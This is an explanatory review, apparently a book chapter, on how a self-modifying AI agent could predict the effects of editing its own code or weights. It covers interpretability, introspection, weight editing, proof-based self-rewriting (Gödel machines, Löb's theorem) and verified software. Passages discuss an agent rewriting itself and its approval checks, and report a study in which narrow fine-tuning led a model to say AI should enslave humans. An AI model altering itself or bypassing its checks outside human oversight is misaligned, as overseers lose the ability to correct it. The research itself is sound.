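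The robot moved its joints and recorded its sensor readings. A program then searched for arrangements of body parts that would explain the readings, and kept 15 candidate models. It simulated possible movements on all of them and chose the movement for which their predictions disagreed most. The robot performed this movement, and the program used the new readings to revise the models. After 16 movements, the robot used the best model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot repeated the process, found that its body had changed and developed a different gait.

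Robots that chose movements at random instead of by disagreement were less likely to find the correct arrangement of parts. An agent could also use disagreement to choose experiments on its own code. Suppose it keeps losing track of the user's instructions and has two possible explanations: `condenser` discards them, or the base model ignores them in long conversations. Turning `condenser` off would distinguish between the two, but repeating the failed task would not.

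Code is harder to model in this way than a body. The robot's designers supplied a physics simulator and a list of possible parts, so only the arrangement was unknown. Also, a small change in a joint angle usually has a small effect on movement, whereas changing one character in a program may have no effect or stop it from running. Similar changes to code often have different effects, so a few experiments may not be enough to predict what another change will do.

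### Learning from thousands of mutations

Neural Change Prediction deals with this by running far more experiments. Plein and colleagues, including Zeller, took 44 small Python functions from a collection of programs for testing automatic repair. A mutation tool then made every possible edit of certain types to each function, such as changing an operator, a condition or the value given to a variable. The researchers ran the original and altered versions on the same inputs, more than 3 million runs in total, and recorded what each version did. They used samples of these results to train GPT-4.1-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

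The trained model can predict the output after an edit. With further training, it can also find or write an edit that would produce a desired output. The table gives its accuracy for single edits that do not cause an error.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of an edit | 33.3% | 87.1% |
| Find the line to edit | 9.6% | 82.6% |
| Write an edit with the desired behaviour | 12.8% | 68.5% |

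Plein and colleagues report 95% accuracy at predicting the effects of edits, compared with 10% to 33% for existing models. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 95% comes from a larger set of 5,241 samples, of which about 61% crashed or timed out. The trained model recognised 99% of those failures. The lower figures come from untrained GPT-4.1-mini on edits that ran successfully. On those edits, training raised accuracy from 33.3% to 87.1%, still a large improvement. Much stronger models are now available and would probably start from a higher baseline.

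The results after training also count a task as solved if any of up to five attempts was correct. The extra attempts made little difference to predicting effects, where the first attempt was right 84.3% of the time, but the first attempt at finding the right line was correct only 66.0% of the time. An agent that does not know the answer has to run the edited program to find out which attempt is correct.

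When the researchers made two or three edits to a function at once, the model's accuracy at predicting the effect rose to 96.8%. They attribute this to more training data, since they had 74,158 samples of multiple edits and only 2,065 of single ones. However, the model identified every line that needed changing in only 33.6% of these cases, so it was much better at predicting the effect of a given set of edits than at planning edits that had to work together.

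### How far mutation training could extend

The functions averaged 13 lines, and the training and test samples came from variants of the same small programs. The experiment therefore measured how well a model can learn programs it has trained on extensively, rather than how well it can predict the effects of changes to an unfamiliar program. This limitation matters less for self-modification, because a system can train on its own code as much as its computing resources allow.

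The greater obstacle is the number of runs required. The functions contain about 570 lines in total, and single edits produced about 5,600 samples, or ten per line. At that rate, a scaffold of 200,000 lines would need about 2 million runs, which at one minute each would take nearly four years on one machine. A system could share the work among many machines or practise only on the parts it expects to edit, but runs that call a language model would also cost money and give variable results.

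The mutations are also simpler than most real edits. Plein and colleagues leave larger codebases, new features and reorganisations of existing code to future work. They did test a simple kind of configuration, the style rules that control how websites look. After training on a single website template, the model made every requested change correctly under their more lenient scoring. Swapping two elements on a page requires coordinated changes to both, and a model trained specifically on swaps gave a height within 20 pixels of the correct value in only 46.3% of cases.

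### Predicting failures in other services

Su and colleagues study larger systems, in which a coding agent edits one service, passes all of that service's tests and unknowingly breaks another. They define a change's blast set as the components it breaks. To collect training data, they restore a system to a saved state, apply one change, run the checks on every component and record what breaks. They can restore the same state before trying a different change, so any difference between the results is due to the changes.

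They used these records to train a small language model. Its input was the part of the extracted graph near the change, a description of the change, and the results of any earlier checks. On 90 changes to artificial systems that it had not seen in training, the model had an average F1 of 0.571. Simply marking everything reachable in the graph gave 0.431. (These are averages of the F1 for each change, so they do not follow directly from the precision and recall in the earlier table.)

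Reachability did better when a breakage travelled along links in the graph, while the trained model did better on hidden dependencies, with an F1 of 0.304 against reachability's 0.189. The model could partly detect these because the graph often contains other evidence of a missing link. For example, the graph may lack the link by which one service receives another's messages but still include a configuration entry naming the message channel. The model can learn from previous failures that such an entry often accompanies a real dependency. In tests with real software libraries, its advantage on hidden dependencies was smaller, at 0.198 against 0.137.

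Across nine trained versions of the model, reachability would also have missed 85% of the broken components that the model failed to predict. Combining the two methods should therefore help, but many hidden dependencies would still go undetected.

### Why a partial graph leaves an error floor

Suppose two systems have identical extracted graphs, and a developer makes the same change to both. In one, a service breaks because it depends on the changed part through a link missing from the graph. In the other, there is no such link and the service keeps working. A predictor that uses only the graph and the change has to make the same prediction for both systems, however much training it has had.

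If the two systems are equally common, the best prediction is a 50% chance that the service will break. With a breakage scored as 1 and no breakage as 0, the squared error is 0.5², or 0.25, each time. A confident "yes" or "no" would have an error of 0 in one system and 1 in the other, for an average of 0.5. No predictor with this information can have an average error below 0.25. Su and colleagues prove more generally that the lowest possible error is the variation in outcomes among systems that share the same graph and change.

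This variation has two causes. Some components tolerate a change that breaks others with the same dependency, and the graph omits some dependencies. In the artificial systems, 34.8% of the broken components were connected to the change only through links the researchers had removed. More training can bring a predictor closer to the floor, but going below it requires other information, such as the results of a check or the components' code.

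An agent that can read its whole codebase has more information than the graph provides, so its error floor should be lower. It could open `display` and see that the panel fails above 12,000 characters. But the code might not include the outside service's limit of 20,000 characters, so two scaffolds with identical code could still behave differently after the same edit.

### When prediction is worth its cost

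A predictor that gives probabilities can be useful even if it is often wrong. Su and colleagues' scoring gives a penalty of 0.05 for updating a service before a change and 0.25 for leaving one broken, so any service with more than a 20% chance of breaking is worth updating. Reachability can't be used to make this decision because it only marks each service as affected or unaffected.

Su and colleagues also trained a coding agent on the results of past changes and let it decide which services to update. The average number of services it left broken per task fell from 0.600 to 0.363 in the artificial systems and from 0.387 to 0.309 in the systems built from real libraries. They did not compare this with ordinary additional training on code, so some of the improvement may come from extra training in general rather than from learning the consequences of changes.

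Two simpler methods did better than the language model in some tests. A basic statistical model using features of the change and the graph had a higher F1 on the 90 changes. Checking every service that might break, with a penalty of 0.01 per check, scored 0.826 on average, compared with 0.757 for relying on the language model's predictions. Doubling the penalty lowered the score for checking every service to 0.780, which was still higher. All of this assumes that future systems and changes resemble the training data, which may gradually stop being true for a system that keeps modifying itself.

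The language model was most useful for deciding when to test. A trial run of the whole system before every change gave a score of 0.823 and cost 0.050 per task. Running a trial only where the model's predictions suggested it was worthwhile gave the same score and reduced the cost to 0.010. An agent could similarly use an imperfect self-model to reserve full trials for the edits that most need them.

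## When part of the system is a trained neural network

If an agent keeps forgetting the user's instructions in long conversations, it could try to fix its base model instead of its scaffold. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. The examples would be long conversations in which the correct reply still follows the instructions in the user's first message. Fine-tuning might slightly change billions of weights, so the agent should first try to predict what else the model would do differently.

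### Why weights are harder than undocumented code

A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of several thousand numbers. Dozens of layers, each with its own weights, process these lists in turn. The intermediate results are called activations, and the model uses the last ones to calculate how likely each possible next token is.

In the scaffold's line `limit = 10000`, somebody chose the value, named it and put it in a particular file. A neural network's weight is identified only by its position, such as row 212, column 3,077 of a table in layer 14. Training repeatedly adjusted the weight in whichever direction reduced the error on the latest examples, so no programmer had a reason for its value that better records could have preserved.

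Program slicing doesn't help much either. In a typical language model, almost any weight can affect almost any output, so the forward slice from a weight includes most of the later computation.

For experiments, though, weights are more convenient than an old codebase. An agent with the weights file can read every weight, record every activation, change anything and then restore the original exactly. Repeated runs should give the same activations, but *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some did not match closely enough, and that the results depended on the software that ran part of the model.

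### Full access to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, examined how much this kind of access reveals. They studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in computers such as the Commodore 64, which engineers understand completely. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors. A simulator could show the state of every transistor and wire while the chip started one of three video games. Jonas and Kording analysed this data with standard neuroscience methods.

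In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. For another 186, disabling the transistor stopped only one game. These 186 perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game, so a researcher who concluded from this result that some were "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong.

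Other methods were also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in producing it. A statistical test for which regions influence others found only some of the real connections.

None of the methods produced the account Jonas and Kording were looking for, which is the one engineering students learn. In that account, the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and activates the parts it needs, such as an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

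An agent that disabled parts of its base model one at a time could make the same mistake. Suppose disabling one part made the model unable to recall the user's instructions. That part might store the instructions, or it might do something more general that recall depends on. The agent would learn from this test that it shouldn't damage the part, but not how to improve it.

### How interpretability has changed since 2017

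Jonas and Kording claimed only that these methods were not enough to understand the chip, not that understanding it was impossible. They say it would have helped to control which code the chip was running, or to know in advance that it contained adders. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, now run much more tightly controlled experiments.

One method is activation patching. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) gives the example of a model completing "Paris is the capital of". A researcher also runs the model on "Rome is the capital of", copies some activations from that run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes from France to Italy. Because the two prompts differ in only one word, the result shows where the model carries information about the city.

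Researchers can now also study a network in terms of features rather than individual artificial neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as city names. Li and colleagues used lists of about 131,000 features per layer for the model Llama-3.1-8B.

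In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used similar features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model represented Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The traced step is a small part of an operational causal model, because it correctly predicts the effect of an intervention.

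However, the Anthropic researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Li and colleagues also note that such methods have been hard to extend to new models and tasks, and that automated versions often need a lot of computing power. An explanation of one answer also doesn't cover what the same weights do on other inputs, which an agent has to know before it changes the weights.

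### Asking the model about itself

An agent can also ask its base model how it works, but the model may repeat what people have written about similar tasks. The same Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that finds its last digit. When they asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

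A model would be a better source of information about itself if it had privileged access, meaning a way of knowing its own states that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to how people can notice they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. Privileged access would be useful for self-modification but isn't essential, since an agent can also study its weights from outside and use an accurate account obtained that way to choose edits.

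*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for privileged access by asking models to predict their own behaviour. For example, a model had to predict the second character of its output if it were given a certain sentence to complete. The researchers then gave it the sentence and compared its output with the prediction. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer. After training on 30,000 such questions, it reached 49.4% on new sets of tasks.

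They also trained other models on the same facts about the first one. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6%.

This advantage did not extend to every task. The models did no better than simple guessing at predicting the length of their response or the main character of a story they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama itself at predicting when hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer (76.5% against 74.5%).

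Binder and colleagues suspect that a model works out its next word internally, then answers the question about it. This would explain why the models failed on long outputs, but it would also mean that they were partly running themselves rather than using knowledge of how they worked. Binder and colleagues point out that anyone can get the same information by running the model.

One of their experiments came closer to self-modification. After the self-prediction training, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 of another model's answers, which changed its behaviour. On questions where its old and new behaviour differed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so its self-knowledge had partly updated. But GPT-4o made these predictions after the fine-tuning, whereas an agent needs them before it decides to make the change.

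### Evidence against privileged access

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two models differ. They therefore compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They measured how likely each model was to produce a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, then asked it which sentence was better.

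If a model had privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model. The answers did not, and a similar test on predicting words gave the same result. The models had not been trained in self-prediction, so such training might still create some privileged access.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its next word. They accept this as a minimal example of introspection.

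*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard for introspection. The process must be more reliable than any other that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's experiments, models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature than that of other models, presumably because the clues are in the text.

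*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion with a new benchmark. It reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (how they tend to respond), but that this ability does not easily carry over between models or tasks.

### Injecting a concept

These experiments test what a model knows about its outputs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's models could report a change to their activations:

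1. He recorded a model's activations as it read a request to talk about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept.
2. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its mind, and asked whether it noticed one.
3. On some trials, he added the "dust" pattern to the activations while the model answered.
4. He counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified it correctly.

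Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and injection strength, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It usually missed weak injections, and strong ones could make its answers incoherent. Lindsey stresses that this ability is unreliable and that models may invent other details about what they experienced.

A model might also pass this test by detecting that something is unusual, without identifying what it is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had done reasonably well on the original test, but they often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when prompt manipulation was one of the possible answers, they could not reliably distinguish it from injection. Singh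 and colleagues could not run the experiment on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) also separates noticing a disturbance from knowing its content, and finds that models can notice a disturbance without reliably identifying it. An agent with this ability might detect a fault in its base model but would still have to find out what the fault was.

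Singh and colleagues compare introspection to reflection in programming languages. A reflective program has descriptions of its own state. A language model always uses its activations, but that doesn't show that it has descriptions of them. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number was too high could also pass an injection test.

### Comparing the model with an outside observer

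Rubin and colleagues gave a language model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations while it read one of them, and asked it which one. They also used 288 labelled examples to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to answer the same question.

The experiment used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published versions from many stages of its training. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance, at 11.1%. For the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even before training, with random weights, a probe was right 37.2% of the time.

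The finished model's accuracy also depended on which layer Rubin and colleagues disturbed. It was 89.6% for the first layer and 37.7% for layer 6. Some of the probe's advantage comes from its labelled examples, which the model did not have. But an agent can train a probe too, and these results suggest it would often learn more from the probe than from asking its base model.

### Training a model to explain itself

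Li and colleagues trained models to predict the results of interpretability experiments. In one task, a model had to predict whether activation patching would change an answer, and to what. In another, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the model had to predict what the answer would be without the hint. The table shows how often three explainers gave a completely correct prediction about Qwen3-8B.

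| Explainer | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, and Qwen3-8B learned to predict itself better than Llama did. In each case, the explainer was a separate trained copy, while the model it explained stayed the same.

An explainer can start as a close relative of the model it describes, rather than an exact copy. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 and the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1, and did considerably worse on other kinds of activation. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the models' activations are. An explainer might therefore remain useful after a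 small change to the weights, although Li and colleagues did not test this over a series of changes.

A trained explainer may also answer correctly by relying on something that usually accompanies the signal it is supposed to report, instead of the signal itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes reducing this by training the model on cases where researchers have altered the signal directly. The paper leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training.

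Li and colleagues recommend checking self-explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Their tasks involve only temporary changes to inputs and activations. To learn about lasting changes, an explainer would need examples of altered weights and their effects, much like the mutation experiments on Python functions. Each altered model would need broad testing, because the change could affect its answer to almost any question.

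### Predicting the effect of a small change

In one respect, weights are easier to predict than code, because a tiny change to them normally has a tiny effect on the network's output probabilities. Let *f* be some score that depends smoothly on these probabilities, θ the current weights and δ a small change to them. Then

*f*(θ + δ) ≈ *f*(θ) + ∇*f*(θ) · δ

where ∇*f*(θ), called the gradient, lists how quickly the score rises or falls as each weight increases.

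For example, *f* could be the probability that the model gives the right reply in one long conversation. Suppose it rises by 0.3 per unit increase in one weight and falls by 0.1 per unit increase in another. If the agent increases the first weight by 0.02 and the second by 0.01, the probability should rise by about 0.006 − 0.001 = 0.005. A computer can calculate the gradient for all the weights at once, usually with about as much computation as a few runs of the model.

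The approximation becomes less accurate as the change gets larger, and fine-tuning usually takes many steps. The agent also has to choose the score in advance. Even if it calculated the effect on many scores, it could miss a change in something it had not thought to measure.

### Side effects of editing a fact

Some methods try to limit side effects by changing a single fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching to find which layers a model relied on to recall a fact, then adjusted one table of weights in those layers. After one edit, the model treated the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome.

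If the tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy, and its nearby landmarks are different. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested about 5,000 edits for such consequences and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. An edit can therefore change the answer the agent checks but leave the model inconsistent on related questions.

Knowing where a model stores a fact may not help much with editing it either. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where patching had the greatest effect was generally not a good guide to the best layer to edit. Like the map of disabled transistors, patching showed that a part was involved in a behaviour but not how to change it.

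Wanli Yang and colleagues (2024) found that a single edit using Meng and colleagues' method could sometimes ruin a model's general performance. Further research traced many of these collapses to an inconsistency in the editing program, and correcting the inconsistency largely prevented them. So an agent that edits weights also needs to understand the ordinary code that makes the edits.

### How narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misbehaviour

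Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The training data contained nothing about ethics or the role of AI. But when they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

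The effect depended on the context of the code. In another version of the training data, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the resulting model did not show the same broad misbehaviour. The code was equally insecure in both versions, so an agent that checked only the code would have missed the difference in the users' requests.

Interpretability research has since partly explained this. OpenAI researchers (2025) found that features associated with morally questionable characters became more active after such fine-tuning, and showed that these features could produce or suppress the misbehaviour. This suggests that the training strengthened a general tendency the model already had.

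Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to predict, before training, which traits fine-tuning would strengthen. They identified directions in a model's activations that corresponded to traits such as malice, flattery and making things up, then measured how strongly a set of training examples pointed in each direction. They worked with fairly small models and a few traits chosen in advance. The method would not warn an agent about a trait that nobody had thought to look for.

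### Which standards current methods meet

Current methods can often meet the least demanding standard, which is predicting whether a change will achieve its aim. For example, the agent could reasonably expect fine-tuning on enough good examples to make its base model follow instructions better in long conversations. It would base this prediction mostly on experience with training, and would not need to know which weights mattered or why.

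Current methods only partly meet the standard for regressions. They can give useful warnings about particular scores and traits, but there is no full list of a language model's behaviors, as there is of a program's functions. Even recall is therefore hard to calculate, because an evaluation counts only the breakages that its questions reveal. An agent that fine-tunes its base model has to rely on broad testing afterwards, and should keep the old weights in case it needs to restore them.

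No current method can guarantee that a large language model will still follow a rule, such as asking before every destructive command, after fine-tuning. A single approval function in the scaffold would enforce the rule regardless of the model's weights, as long as the function's code is correct and the agent cannot bypass or change it.

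## Proving that a change is safe before making it

Before each edit, an agent could try to prove that its approval function is correct and that nothing can bypass it. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Finding a proof may take years, but a short program can check it quickly.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents the most ambitious plan for self-modification by proof. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It has two main parts that run side by side. A problem solver does the ordinary work, such as controlling a robot, while a proof searcher looks for improvements to any of the code, including the searcher's own.

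Besides the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, the proof searcher starts with axioms that describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- what the memory contains at the start, including the whole program
- what the designers know about how the environment responds, which may be only a range of possible probabilities
- which events count as rewards, and what each computation costs
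- the utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise, such as its expected total reward over the rest of its life

The program can include a description of itself without a regress, for the same reason that a quine can print itself. These axioms are an unusually exact self-model, because the machine can deduce the effects of an edit from them whenever a proof exists. It changes itself as follows:

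1. The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques. A proof technique can read the machine's memory, write a proposed rewriting program, and extend a proof by adding an axiom or applying a rule. None of its instructions can add an invalid step.
2. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. This states that, at a given time, running the rewriting program has higher utility than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search.
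3. If it is, and the given time has not passed, the rewriting program takes control. It may replace anything in the software, including the searcher.

An agent built this way could raise its limit on tool outputs to 50,000 characters only after proving that making the edit now leads to more expected reward than continuing to look for a better edit.

### What kind of optimum the machine reaches

Schmidhuber proves that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal in the sense that switching to it is better than continuing to search. Because the search could find any other rewrite later, a proof that switching is better takes all those alternatives into account.

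The new program need not be the best possible one. If the current searcher is so slow that it would find nothing else in the machine's lifetime, a tiny improvement is better than waiting. The result also depends on the axioms being consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. They must also be true of the actual hardware and environment, or the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the change scores better under the old one.

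The Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove to be beneficial. In reply to objections based on Rice's theorem, Schmidhuber argues that a machine with a limited life deals with only a limited number of events. This limit removes the obstacle in principle, but the proofs could still be far too long to find.

### Why nobody has built a practical one

Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof techniques, giving less to longer ones. If there are *K* possible instructions, a technique of *l* instructions gets a share of about 1/*K*^*l*. With 64 instructions to choose from, a technique of 20 instructions gets one step in 64^20, or about 10^36. At a billion steps a second, the searcher would need more than 10^27 seconds to run one step of it. Schmidhuber can still call the search optimal in its order of complexity, because this factor doesn't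 grow as the tasks get harder. Yampolskiy considers such methods optimal in theory but computationally infeasible in practice.

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described an attempt to build a Gödel machine in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He had written a reflective programming system, Sleight, that gives a program about 50 million chances a second to pause a process and inspect it. He was still encoding the system's operating rules in a program that the system itself could run. It was also unclear how well automated theorem provers could handle code that was running with limited resources and contained the prover itself.

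Steunebrink was working on a different kind of self-improving system at the same time, and suspected that such systems would need to be tested and corrected as they grew. Later researchers mostly relied on this approach. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) lists several descendants of the Gödel machine built on language models, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces proof with testing.

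### Löb's theorem

Steunebrink also mentioned a possible theoretical hurdle, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb showed that T can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ. T therefore can't prove the formula for every statement φ, even though the formula means only that φ is true if T proves it.

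The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as a quine does. L says "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose that T proves □φ → φ:

1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it has done so. L and □L together imply φ, so T proves φ as well. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
2. Combining this with the assumption that □φ → φ, T proves □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is exactly what L says, so T proves L.
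4. Having proved L, T can also prove □L. With step 2, it then proves φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The obstacle to trusting a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, apply the theorem to agents that build similar agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster agent that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't check each of the successor's future actions, because finding those actions is the work it wants the successor to do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this kind of reasoning, which they call Vingean reflection.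 The agent needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish the first statement by reading the successor's code. But if T proved the second statement for every action, by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every action is safe, including wiping the user's disk. If T proves only true things, it therefore can't prove the second statement, and the agent can't use this argument to approve a successor with the same standards as its own.

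A Gödel machine can run into the same obstacle when it rewrites its proof searcher. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the searcher twice as fast. But finding future rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good, and the only evidence for that is that the machine will have proved them useful. It would need another argument, such as that the faster searcher leaves more time for the problem solver.

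### Workarounds and what they give up

One solution is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can trust one that uses T₄. But each successor uses a system one level lower, so after five replacements the agent uses T and can't approve another successor this way. In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related method in the theorem prover HOL4. They added an axiom that an extremely large infinite set exists, which let them infer "this is true" from "HOL proves this".

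Trying to avoid this loss can lead to a different failure. Yudkowsky describes an agent whose goal is for someone to press a button at some point. If it trusts its successors too easily, it can decide not to press the button today because tomorrow's agent will make sure someone does. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

Another approach uses probabilities instead of proofs. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If it gives a statement a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it can assign probability 1 to the claim that it does so. It can therefore represent its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. Their proof shows that such an assignment exists but doesn't give an algorithm to compute it.

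"Logical Induction", a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements like prices in a market, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit while risking a limited amount. Over time, the algorithm comes to treat its own future probabilities as reliable. But it doesn't provide certainty, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it is far too slow for practical use.

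*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents approve a successor because they expect it to do well, without having proved that it is safe.

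All of these proposals concern idealised agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats self-trust as part of a wider problem. Traditional theories assume that an agent is outside its environment and can model every detail of it, but a real agent is part of the world it models, so its model has to fit inside that world.

### Provers and compilers that verify themselves

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for his doctorate in 2009, replaces its own proof checker without running into Löb's obstacle. It starts with a kernel of about 1,700 lines of Lisp that accepts only very small proof steps. A user can propose a new checker that accepts larger steps. Before installing it, Milawa requires a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the original kernel could prove. Davis used a series of such checkers, and each one verified the proof for the next.

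Milawa only has to prove that the new checker adds nothing to what the kernel can prove, not that its own theorems are true. As a result, later versions can't prove anything that the original logic can't, although their proofs can be much shorter. The reason to trust the kernel is a later proof done outside Milawa, in which Magnus Myreen and Davis used HOL4 to show that the kernel is sound, down to the machine code that runs it.

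Kumar, Myreen and colleagues did something similar with CakeML, their compiler for a version of the programming language ML. They proved in HOL4 that the compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. In 2014, they reported using it to compile itself inside HOL4, which gave them a binary and a proof that the binary correctly implements the compiler. This rules out a back door like Thompson's unless it is in HOL4 or the hardware. Davis's work took one doctoral project, while a group of researchers has been extending CakeML for more than a decade.

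### What it cost to verify an operating-system kernel

seL4 shows what proof costs for software that controls a real machine. It is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that manages memory and decides which programs may communicate. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its C code does what a formal specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only about two.

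At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a scaffold of 200,000 lines would take about 250 person-years and 4.6 million lines of proof. Tangled code would probably take more work per line, because the team designed seL4 to be easy to verify.

For a system that keeps modifying itself, the effort of updating a proof matters more than the effort of writing the original. Klein and colleagues measured this when they added interrupts and new memory management to their design. They changed about 12% of the existing prototype code and added another 37%. Updating the proofs took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the time already spent on verification. Changes to separate features took much less effort.

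### When there is no specification

seL4's specification describes how the kernel should behave, independently of the C code. A poorly documented codebase has no such description, so a prover has nothing to compare the code with. An agent could write one by reading the code, but it would then risk recording the bugs as requirements.

Suppose `condenser` shortens a long conversation by deleting the older half, including the user's original instructions. A specification recovered from its code might say "keep the most recent half of the entries", and the agent could prove that the code meets it. If the agent later tried to keep the user's first message as well, the proof would fail because the repaired code no longer matches the specification, so the agent would reject the repair and keep the fault. Tools that infer rules from recorded runs of a program have the same problem when those runs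 contain the faulty behaviour.

This matters less when an edit should not change behaviour. If the agent only wants to make `condenser` faster, it can use the old version as the specification and try to prove that the new version always gives the same output. It does not need to know why the program deletes the older half. But a new version that always gives the same output also has the same bugs, so this approach works for optimisation and reorganisation but not for repairs.

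### Proving one property without understanding the rest

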